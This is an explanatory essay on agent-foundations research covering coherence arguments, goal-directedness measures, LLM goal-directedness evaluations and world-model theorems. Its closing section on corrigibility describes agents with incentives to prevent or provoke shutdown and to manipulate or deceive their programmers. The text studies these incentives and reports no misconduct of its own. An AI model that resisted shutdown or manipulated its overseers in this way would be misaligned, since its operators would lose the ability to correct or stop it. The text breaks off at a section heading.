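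A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern covers agents that avoid such mistakes. If an agent's choices between gambles obey a few axioms, one of which forbids cycles like the shopper's, then one can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always picks the gamble with the highest average, or expected, utility. Some readers went further and concluded that an advanced AI would be coherent and so would maximise expected utility, and that it would therefore pursue goals and want resources and survival as means to them.

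### Any behaviour maximises something

Shah's objection is that maximising expected utility is compatible with any behaviour at all. Take any policy π that picks a definite action after each history *h*, and define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The policy earns 1 at every step, the maximum possible, so it maximises this utility function. A robot that only twitches is therefore a perfect utility maximiser. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, from AI Impacts, credits Shah with the point that, whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that ranks that history above every other. Even the shopper could be coherent if she wanted to go round the circle and was willing to pay three pennies to do it.

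In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez restates the argument that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not make a system goal-directed. Fernandez accepts this as technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

The argument requires a utility function defined over whole histories, including the agent's own actions. If utility depends only on the final state of the world, the shopper's trades are a loss, because she has the same banana and less money. But that restriction is too tight for ordinary use, since people also care about how things come about. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem allows either kind of utility function. In a world without chance, it requires little more than preferences without cycles,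 and it would be odd if such preferences alone made a machine dangerous.

Coherence arguments still support a weaker claim about how an agent should trade off outcomes under uncertainty if it cares about them. Some defenders of the original argument say it was only ever meant to show this. Making a prediction about AI from this claim requires a separate reason to expect AI systems to care about outcomes. Training is an obvious candidate, because developers who reward a system for results will tend to train out strategies that cycle without making progress. This is a good reason to expect goal-directed AI, but it comes from how systems are trained, not from the theorem.

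Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence arguments still imply a pressure toward goal-directed behaviour, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. An agent that notices it is losing pennies by its own standards has a reason to repair its preferences. But the pressure seems to work only on agents that already care somewhat about outcomes, because a shopper who enjoys the round trip has nothing to repair.

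### Kosoy's measure

If every behaviour maximises some utility function, a useful measure of goal-directedness has to rule out utility functions made to fit the behaviour. Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a mathematical approach to alignment called the learning-theoretic agenda, proposed on the forum to do this by penalising complex utility functions. The idea came from correspondence with Adam Shimi, who co-wrote the 2021 literature review on goal-directedness.

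Write *K*(*x*) for the length of the shortest program that produces *x*. Under Kosoy's definition, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least *g* if there are a utility function *U* and a set of beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π, judged by *U* and ζ, satisfies

$$K(\pi') \geq D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta) + K(U) + g.$$

The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\zeta_0 \| \zeta)$ is a penalty for beliefs that depart from a general-purpose starting point, $\zeta_0$. Suppose the goal takes 200 bits to describe and the penalty is 100 bits, while the shortest policy that does as well takes 1,300 bits. Then *g* is 1,000, and a short description of a goal accounts for a lot of complicated behaviour. Shah's made-to-fit utility function contains a copy of the policy, so it takes about as many bits to describe as the policy does, and *g* is about zero.

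One difficulty is that "do whatever is best for *U* given ζ" is itself a short description of an optimal policy, which would make *g* small for every optimal agent. Kosoy's first solution was to penalise running time and memory as well as length. She later decided that the simpler version also works, because $\zeta_0$, a mixture of all computable hypotheses, is itself uncomputable. A policy with unlimited *g* then has to be uncomputable too, which makes it an ideal to compare real agents with. ADAM, a later measure from the same agenda, may give low scores to some very agentic programs because explicit optimisation algorithms are short, according to a comment under *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023*.

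### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The causal group's measure is based on prediction. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024), a paper by researchers at Imperial College, Oxford and DeepMind, turns Dennett's intentional stance into a numerical score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

To apply it, one needs to know what behaviour a goal predicts. Assuming perfect pursuit would be too strict, since a clumsy agent can still have a goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of expected utility that the agent could reach. For each level they take the policy that reaches it while being as random as possible in all other respects, which is the policy with maximum entropy. Such a policy assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its level of success. Write $M_{\mathcal{U}}$ for the set of all these policies. The score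 of an observed policy π is

$$\text{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{q \in M_{\mathcal{U}}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi} \sum_{D} \left[ \ln q(D \mid o_D) - \ln \frac{1}{n_D} \right].$$

The sum runs over the agent's decisions *D*. Before each decision, the agent observes $o_D$ and has $n_D$ options. The first logarithm is high when the goal-based model gave a high probability to what the agent did. The second is the score of a uniform guess, so MEG measures how much better the best goal-based prediction does than chance.

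In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes either towards it or away. Its utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if not. For a single decision like this, the maximum-entropy policies all have the form

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta \cdot \mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s])}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\beta \cdot \mathbb{E}[U \mid d',s])}.$$

The number β stands for how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it goes to the cheese more and more often. Suppose an observed mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best model has β = ln 2, which also gives the cheese a probability of 0.8. Its average log-probability is

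$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50.$$

A uniform guess gets ln(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. The unit is the nat, which is what natural logarithms give. The same calculation for other mice gives:

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | MEG in nats |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| Never | 0.69 |

The last two rows look odd in that a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it. The scores match because a negative β predicts the avoidance perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues defend the equal scores by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident. They add that anyone who prefers a signed measure can make the score negative when the agent does worse than chance.

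Doubling every utility does not change the score, because the best β halves. The score adapts a method from inverse reinforcement learning, the practice of inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. The older method was flawed because its result depended on the scale of the utilities. Inserting a utility function directly into it amounts to fixing β at 1. A mouse that always gets the cheese would then have an average log-probability of −0.13. Doubling the utilities would raise this to −0.018, although nothing about the mouse or its preferences had changed.

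MEG is also zero if the agent's decisions cannot affect the utility. The maximum MEG is the sum of $\ln n_D$ over all decisions, so an agent with ten binary decisions can score up to 6.9 nats. Scores from tasks of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

### Does MEG answer Shah?

Any behaviour is optimal under a utility function that gives every outcome the same value. MEG scores such a function 0, because the function predicts only uniformly random behaviour and so does no better than chance. A robot that twitches at random also scores 0, whatever utility function one tries.

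The made-to-fit utility function is harder to deal with. When nobody knows the goal, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a whole class of utility functions, and a large enough class will contain Shah's. They acknowledge that every deterministic policy has the maximum score with respect to its own actions. To address this, they have the analyst choose target variables that exclude the actions, such as the states of the environment, and consider only utility functions of those variables. A robot that twitches in a fixed sequence without moving from its spot scores 0 if the only target variable is its location, but it can score the maximum again if the target variables include the positions of its limbs.

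So MEG avoids Shah's objection only because the analyst chooses which variables to measure goal-directedness towards, much as Kosoy's measure avoids it by penalising complexity. MacDermott and colleagues mention a complexity penalty as an alternative. They also say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative. The opposite mistake is to leave out the variable that the system's goal concerns, which makes the score misleadingly low. They conclude that MEG measures the evidence that a set of variables gives about a policy's goal-directedness, and that finding no such evidence doesn't show that the policy has no goals.

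*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises the definition on conceptual and technical grounds. It also finds problems with attempts to locate goals inside a model, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. Its conclusion about objectivity has some support, because the score depends on which variables the analyst chooses. However, two analysts who agree on the variables and have the same access to the system will compute the same score, which they could not expect if they relied on intuition.

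Another weakness is that MEG uses only the system's behaviour in its usual circumstances. Two almost identical policies can have very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. A utility function may also predict behaviour well only because it happens to correlate with the real goal. The yes-or-no test in "Discovering Agents" is better in this respect because it depends on how a system responds to interventions. MacDermott and colleagues suggest computing MEG under interventions as well, but leave that to future work. Unlike the test in "Discovering Agents", MEG measures goal-directedness by degree and doesn't require anyone to label some variables as mechanisms.

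One theorem about MEG connects it to the earlier work on incentives. If a decision can affect a distant target *T* only through intermediate variables *S*, so that *S* d-separates the two, then the agent is at least as goal-directed towards *S* as towards *T*. The proof assigns each value of *S* the average utility of the *T* values that follow it. Every policy then has the same expected utility under both utility functions, so both give the same predictions. If an agent pursues a goal for next week that it can affect only through tomorrow's state, an observer can therefore detect goal-directedness towards that state without waiting a week. The theorem does not apply to the recommender that polarises its users, because the post also affects clicks directly.

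### Tests on a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind also pushes it up one square. The agent gets a reward of +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

The algorithm starts with some value of β, computes the corresponding maximum-entropy policy, and compares its expected utility with that of the observed policy. It raises β if the observed policy's expected utility is higher and lowers β if it is lower. For a known utility function, this finds the best β. For an unknown one, the algorithm also adjusts a small neural network that represents the utility function. It may not find the best function, so the result is only a lower bound.

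In the first experiment, the agent followed a good policy but acted at random some fraction of the time:

| Share of random actions | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the fitted utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards zero, as they should, but the large gap between the columns is more surprising. A likely reason is that the maximum-entropy model expects an agent to make mistakes that lose a lot of reward less often than mistakes that lose a little, while these agents were as likely to walk off the cliff as to waste a step. The true reward penalizes the cliff heavily, so it predicted their behaviour badly.

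The second experiment varied the difficulty of the task by making the goal region one to four squares long, with an agent that always acted optimally. In a simpler example, a mouse that always picks the one door out of four with cheese behind it scores ln 4 = 1.39. If three of the four doors have cheese, a mouse that always finds some scores only ln(4/3) = 0.29, because success is weak evidence that it was trying to find cheese.

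| Length of goal region | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the fitted utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward fell as the task got easier, apart from a small rise at the end. The fitted score stayed high because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a goal of reaching only those squares predicted its behavior better than its actual reward did. MEG can therefore identify a goal that the agent's designers never gave it. The first row also shows that the fitted score is only a lower bound, because the fitted utility function scored lower than the true reward, which the network should have been able to approximate.

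These experiments were small and ran on a laptop. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the computation may be intractable for large systems. It also requires the ability to run different policies in the environment.

### Language models that stop measuring

Success also depends on ability, which MEG does not separate from motivation. A mouse with a poor sense of smell may go to the cheese only 80% of the time although it is trying as hard as it can. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, make this criticism of earlier measures, including MEG. One of the co-authors is Rohin Shah, by then at Google DeepMind. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

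$$\text{GD} = \frac{r - r_{\text{random}}}{r_{\text{best}} - r_{\text{random}}}$$

Here *r* is the system's average return on the task, $r_{\text{random}}$ is the average return from acting at random, and $r_{\text{best}}$ is the highest average return that any policy with the system's capabilities could reach. If the best the mouse can do is 80%, its score is (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1. If the best it can do is 90%, its score is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated its capabilities.

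To estimate capability, Everitt and colleagues split a task into parts and test each part separately. Their tasks use three to five virtual blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The four main tasks are:

- **Information gathering:** build the highest possible tower from two blocks after measuring them.
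- **Cognitive effort:** given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible.
- **Plan and execute:** find such a division and build it, although one action in five goes wrong at random and random Wikipedia excerpts sometimes interrupt.
- **Combined:** do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

For the first task, the researchers asked each model in a separate test to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of that size and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. The simulated tower shows what the model could achieve if it took as much care in the full task as in the test.

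"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model ran 30 times on every task and subtask for each number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall slightly short on the information gathering and combined tasks.

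The main reason was that every model measured blocks fewer times when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then built a suboptimal pair of towers without taking them. In a run of the information gathering task, the same model measured the two most promising blocks four times each and built the best possible tower. The extra measurements were worthwhile because averaging four readings halves the typical error of a single reading.

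The scores didn't depend only on ability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given configuration when that was the only task, but no better than other models when they also had to plan it. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar when Everitt and colleagues counted how often each model would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. This is some evidence that the score reflects a stable property of a model, at least in block-building tasks.

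Longer conversations alone could have caused the drop in performance. To check, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts of the task one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length was not the whole explanation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers slightly, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but the encouraged model was still far from its potential.

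The interpretation depends on what else the model is trying to do. Companies may train their models to give short answers and finish quickly, and a model with those goals might stop measuring because it pursues them well. Everitt and colleagues measure only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. This avoids Shah's problem because it doesn't require inferring a utility function from behaviour, but the test can't reveal a goal that the user did not give. It also assumes that the model knows how the parts fit together and that small tasks need less motivation than large ones. Developers have since replaced all eight models with much more capable ones, so the ranking is out of date. The reasoning models of the time often invented the environment's replies to their actions, and Everitt and colleagues could not evaluate them systematically.

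*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines both an agent's behaviour and its internal representations. The researchers first checked what their agent was capable of, then altered its environment and gave it tasks with several goals. The agent handled instrumental goals well and was little affected by changes that kept the difficulty the same, but harder tasks and irrelevant features that looked like goals did affect it. The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations, to test whether these contained information about the goal before and after the agent reasoned. MacDermott and colleagues had suggested that such work might eventually identify which variables a system's goal concerns, which an observer of its behaviour has to guess.

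## Does a capable agent need a model of the world?

Pursuing a goal reliably seems to require knowing how one's actions lead to it. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) made a strong claim of this kind about regulators, devices that control something, as a thermostat controls temperature. They said that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning the two share a structure.

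The forum's work on the question begins with *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2021 post in which John Wentworth says Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper has "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" in mathematics. They prove that the best regulator, once stripped of pointless randomness, always responds in the same way to the same state of the system. They count any such fixed response as a model, so a device that merely copies its input would qualify, however complex the system. Their proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state directly, which leaves the regulator little to model.

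### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth first assumes that the regulator sees only evidence about the state and maximises expected utility. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it calculated the probability of each possible state and based its action on those probabilities alone. This still doesn't show that it calculates them internally. A later post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, extends the original result to outcomes that depend partly on chance.

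Wentworth adds a second round of information to reach a conclusion about the inside of the regulator. Suppose an agent reads a barometer in the morning and keeps a note. In the evening, when it can no longer see the barometer, it has to accept or refuse a bet on rain. Readings A and B both mean a 20% chance of rain, C means 60% and D means 70%. If the bet is always at even odds, the note only has to record whether the chance is above one half. But if the odds could be anything and the agent learns them only in the evening, the note has to distinguish C from D, though never A from B, because some bets are good at 70% and bad at 60%. The shortest note that always allows the best decision therefore records the probability of rain given the reading and nothing else.

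The general theorem has the same two halves. If two observations imply the same probabilities, the same strategy is best after both, so storing the difference wastes memory. If they imply different probabilities, some later task has a different best answer, so the agent must store the difference. The result depends on four conditions:

- The agent decides optimally.
- Information arrives in more than one batch, and the agent has to keep the earlier part until it decides.
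- It stores as little as it can.
- The later information can set enough different tasks to separate any two sets of probabilities.

This result is about internal structure, but its first and third conditions are hard to meet, because trained neural networks make mistakes and are not guaranteed to store only the minimum.

### Selection theorems

Wentworth then proposed a research programme on results of this type in *Selection Theorems* (johnswentworth, 2021). He wants to know what kind of agent a selection process such as evolution, machine learning or market competition tends to produce across a broad class of environments. This includes what data structures represent the agent's goals and beliefs, what passes between them, and how they relate to the physical matter the agent is made of. He counts several existing results as selection theorems, including the coherence theorems, the good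 regulator theorem with his own repair, and the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets. Each covers a small part of the subject, and he expects the main ideas to merge eventually into a few fundamental theorems.

The programme's most ambitious target was to prove that a system that steers distant parts of the world into a relatively small set of states very probably contains a world model and a search process. Wentworth had not yet proved this. The system would have to contain these structures internally, and behaving as if it had a model would not be enough. According to *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Thomas Kwa wrote down the target and offered a prize for it.

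Comments on the *Selection Theorems* post were warm but mixed. Rohin Shah said the programme could plausibly give a better picture of agency, though he was more excited about studying particular routes to AGI. A reviewer, DragonGod, called the programme the most promising approach in agent foundations but doubted that "agent" was the right category, since a language model trained only to predict text may not fit it. About two years later, Kwa commented that he had seen little research on selection theorems since.

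### Robust agents and causal models

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a result about what an agent must have learned if it keeps making good decisions when its environment changes. The result closely resembles what forum researchers were looking for.

Suppose that, of every ten patients on a ward, three have an infection and a fever, one has an infection without a fever, two have a fever without an infection, and four have neither. Infection and fever go together, but these figures don't show which causes the other. A nurse then gives everyone a drug that removes fever. If infection causes fever, four patients in ten are still infected, but if fever causes infection, the rate falls to two in ten, the rate among patients who had no fever before the drug. To make good decisions after this change, a doctor needs to know which causes the other.

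Richens and Everitt describe the task with a causal influence diagram that has one decision and one utility. Their assumptions are:

- The decision does not affect any of the environment variables that influence the utility. The doctor's choice, for instance, does not change who is infected. Classification tasks fit this description, but most control problems do not.
- The best policy depends on the environment, so no single choice is always right.
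- The agent performs well after every *local* intervention. These are changes that set a variable, or transform its value, without reference to other variables. The agent must also cope with any random mixture of such changes.

The theorem holds even when the agent is told which change has occurred. This makes the theorem stronger, because an agent needs at least the same knowledge to cope with changes it isn't told about.

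**The switching point.** The proof recovers causal facts by finding where the agent changes its mind. Suppose the doctor must decide whether to isolate a patient whom she can't examine. She scores 1 for isolating an infected patient or leaving a healthy one alone, and 0 otherwise. Let *p* be the infection rate on a ward where everyone has had the fever drug. On a second ward, everyone is infected. She learns that the patient comes from the first ward with probability *q* and otherwise from the second. Not isolating beats isolating by

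$$q(1-2p) - (1-q).$$

This is zero when $q = 1/(2(1-p))$, so an optimal doctor isolates the patient when *q* is below that value and leaves him alone when it is above. An observer who varies *q* and sees the doctor switch at 0.83 can infer from her decisions alone that *p* is 0.4, and therefore that removing the fever left the infection rate unchanged. A switch at 0.63 would mean that *p* is 0.2 and that fever is a cause of infection.

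Repeating this with other interventions gives the whole causal graph over the variables that influence the utility, and all its probabilities. Richens and Everitt prove that this works for "almost all" environments. The exceptions require a precise coincidence, such as a variable that changes an outcome's spread but not its average, and so never affects the best decision.

**Imperfect agents.** The second theorem allows the agent to fall short of the best expected utility by up to δ, its regret. The observer can then recover an approximate model. Write θ for the true probability that a variable takes a certain value given its direct causes, and $\hat\theta$ for the observer's estimate of it. For every such probability in the model,

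$$|\hat\theta - \theta| \leq \gamma(\delta).$$

The function γ is zero when δ is zero and grows linearly while δ is small. In the example, a doctor with a permitted loss of 0.05 could switch anywhere between 0.79 and 0.875, which places *p* between 0.37 and 0.43. Doubling the permitted loss roughly doubles the range for *p*, to between 0.33 and 0.45. Weak causal links may be missing from the recovered graph.

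A third theorem gives the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret policies after such changes, and for any other utility defined on the same variables. Richens and Everitt suggest that this might explain how training on a narrow objective can produce general competence. They also note that the theorem doesn't guarantee training will succeed, because the data may not contain enough information to identify the causal structure.

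### General agents and longer goals

*General agents contain world models*, by Richens, Abel, Bellot and Everitt, keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. Unlike the 2024 theorems, it allows actions to change the environment's state. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and every state is reachable from every other. Its rules are fixed transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′.

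"World model" has many meanings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators among them. In the theorem, the term means an approximation of the transition probabilities with bounded error, so a map of the current state alone would not count.

A simple goal is to reach some state now, at the next time step or eventually. Several such goals in a fixed order form a sequence, and the number of goals in the sequence is its depth. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as when a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault. An agent with failure rate δ at depth *n* achieves every goal of depth up to *n* with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

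Given such an agent, an observer can recover each transition probability with an error of at most

$$\left| \hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a) \right| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)(1 - P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If the true probability is 0.7, the bound works out as follows:

| Goal depth *n* | Maximum error, δ = 0.1 | Maximum error, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
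| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

An agent that achieves even a tenth of the best possible success rate on very long tasks must carry accurate information about its environment, except about rare events. For an event with a true probability of 0.001, the maximum error at a depth of 101 and δ = 0.1 is 0.005, five times the probability.

This proof also relies on finding a switching point. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens with probability 0.7. An observer gives it a choice of two goals for ten pushes: have the door open at most *r* times, or have it open more than *r* times. The robot must commit at the start, say by turning left for the first goal and right for the second. An optimal robot turns right if *r* is 6 or less and left if *r* is 7 or more, because the median number of openings is 7. From this switch, the observer can infer that the door opens with a probability between roughly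 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred pushes, the range shrinks to about 0.69 to 0.70. The theorem assumes competence at all goals up to depth *n*, but the proof uses only a small set of these either-or goals.

**Agents that look one step ahead.** The bound is useless at depth 1, where the denominator is zero. A second theorem shows that no other method would help, because an agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next state while its policy puts no bounds on the transition probabilities. For instance, it may need to know which door is more likely to open, but not how likely either is to open. Such agents don't need a world model in the paper's sense.

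Richens and colleagues trained agents on random experience of a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With more experience, the agents could handle deeper goals. At every depth tested, though, each agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's main assumption. A simplified extraction algorithm still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover them in practice, although the environment was very small.

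Together, the two papers imply that an agent needs more knowledge to cope with new environments than with new goals. If fever and infection are both part of the current state, a planner can pursue any goal using the transition probabilities, which are compatible with either one causing the other. The causal direction matters only when someone intervenes on fever or infection.

### In the policy or in the agent?

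Both papers conclude that the agent "must have learned" a model of its environment, but they prove only that anyone who knows the whole policy, and enough about the set-up, can calculate one. The policy could be an enormous table that lists the best action for every goal and every history. An observer's algorithm could recover the 0.7 for the sticky door by combining many entries, but 0.7 need not appear in the table, and an agent following the table never uses it to choose an action.

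Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They say the theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and that the theorem does not support deeper claims about what the agent knows. The paper's title in the conference proceedings is *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), while the preprint's title has "contain" instead of "need". Neither verb quite fits the table, but "need" more easily suggests that the agent consults its model.

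Nobody could store such a table for a realistic environment. A trained network has to compress what it learns, and keeping something like a model is an obvious way to do so. The need to compress is a good reason to expect real agents to have internal models, but it is an additional premise. Wentworth makes a similar premise explicit by requiring the agent to store as little as possible, which lets him draw a conclusion about the agent's memory. The DeepMind theorems don't need this premise and apply to imperfect agents, but their conclusion is only about the information in the policy.

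Experiments on a network's internals can provide the missing evidence. Richens and Everitt describe 2022 work by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Li's team found a representation of the board in the network's activations. When they altered it, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. The lookup table would fail this test because it has no representation to alter. In the 2025 paper, Richens and colleagues object that this kind of test risks circularity, because adapting correctly to interventions already amounts to having a causal model. That objection seems too harsh. The network's predictions could have stayed the same after the change, so passing the test was informative.

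The proofs also rely on what the observer knows and controls. In the 2024 proof, the observer knows the agent's utility function and which variables make up the environment. In the 2025 proof, the observer knows the states and can set the agent any goal. The extracted model is therefore in the observer's terms, and the agent might divide up the world differently. The model also describes the real environment, to within the error bound, rather than the agent's beliefs. Richens and colleagues show that the same algorithm recovers the agent's own model, right or wrong, if the agent acts almost optimally by that model's standards, but this version assumes from the start that the agent has a model.

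A different challenge comes from artificial life, a field that builds simple lifelike systems. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, point out that the field has produced many systems that perform tasks apparently without a model. Their alternative theorem concerns what an observer can read into a successful regulator, much as Biehl and Virgo's earlier definition of an agent depends on an interpretation. These systems don't contradict the DeepMind theorems, which apply only to agents that are competent across many goals or many environments. A robot that does one thing well can lack a model of the world, as the short-sighted agent can. The examples show why the theorems need that condition, and why the claim about "every good regulator" was too broad.

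Richens and colleagues' practical conclusion, that their theorem removes a key motivation for "model-free" training, is harder to defend. In this kind of training, a system learns good actions without an explicit model of its environment. The theorem does imply that such a system can't become general without learning how its environment works. But developers may still prefer the method if training produces that knowledge without their having to build a model by hand.

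Later work has relaxed the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, and shows that even less general agents contain enough information to reconstruct a model. Nayebi's UAI paper *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves what he calls "selection theorems", the forum's term. He requires only low average regret, and concludes that performing well under uncertainty requires a world model and a memory that works like a set of beliefs.

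### What behaviour leaves undetermined

The extraction theorems assume that an observer can question an agent about a vast range of goals or environments, but in practice he has usually seen the agent in only a few environments. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well he could then predict what it will do in a new one. They assume that a world model guides the agent's behaviour, and derive bounds on how it might behave there. These bounds are a theoretical limit on prediction from behaviour alone.

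The ward shows why there must be such a limit. Suppose a doctor isolates anyone whose chance of infection is above 30%. On the ordinary ward, she isolates patients with a fever, whose chance is 60%, but not the others, whose chance is 20%. She would do this whether she believed that infection causes fever or that fever causes infection. Then everyone receives the drug and nobody has a fever. If she believes that infection causes fever, she puts the chance of infection at 40% and isolates everyone. If she believes that fever causes infection, she puts it at 20% and isolates no one. An observer who knew her goal exactly and had watched her for years on the ordinary ward could not predict which she would do.

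This matters for safety testing because developers test a system and then release it into conditions the tests didn't cover. The extraction theorems offer a solution in principle, because an observer could learn the doctor's belief by asking her about hypothetical wards. However, the observer would have to trust that her answers matched what she would do.

### Did the forum get its answer?

Both DeepMind theorem papers cite *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, but only to support the criticism that the 1970 theorem could be trivially true. They present their own results as less ambiguous replacements, and Richens and Everitt call theirs "a more precise, causal good regulator theorem". Neither paper's discussion of the 1970 theorem mentions that Wentworth's post also proves a replacement, so a reader who knew the post only from these citations would think it was only a critique.

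Forum writers have treated the 2024 result as part of their own programme. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post written for an agent foundations fellowship run by Alex Altair, calls it the "Causal Good Regulator Theorem" and discusses it in the context of the selection theorems agenda. This classification is reasonable, since Wentworth had already accepted a NeurIPS paper on learning algorithms as "definitely a selection theorem" when one of its co-authors mentioned it under his post. A paper could therefore qualify even if it appeared at an academic conference and did not describe itself as a selection theorem.

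The question remains open by Kwa's standard, though. He asked for a proof that a system which steers the world contains a world model and a search process. The DeepMind theorems do not cover search, and they locate the model in the policy, a complete description of the agent's behaviour.

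## When will an agent accept being shut down?

Switching off an agent usually stops it from achieving its goal, so an agent that can influence its off switch will often have an instrumental control incentive on the switch. In 2014, researchers at MIRI and FHI tried to design an agent without this incentive, and the causal group returned to the problem in 2023.

### The five conditions

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it meets at least these four requirements. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them. It repairs safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds new agents, which must be corrigible too. MIRI's *New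 paper* (2014) announced that an AI and ethics workshop at AAAI had accepted *Corrigibility*.

Soares and colleagues want an agent that never has a reason to look for ways to mislead its programmers. They reject penalising deception, because an agent that gains from it would look for forms the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this to taking a toaster design that burns the bread and adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

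They study a small version of the problem with one button and three steps. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. One utility function, $U_N$, describes the agent's normal task and may contain mistakes. Another, $U_S$, rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them into a single utility function that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if the programmers press the button.
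2. It has no incentive to prevent them from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get anyone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises $U_N$.

A fixed reward for obeying the button is hard to get right. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. If shutting down is worth 4, the agent expects 7, so it would give up 1 to prevent the press and end up with 9. If shutting down is worth 20, the agent does best by making sure the programmers press the button, perhaps by behaving badly. A reward of 10 removes both incentives, but only until the value the agent expects from normal operation changes.

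### Why indifference fails

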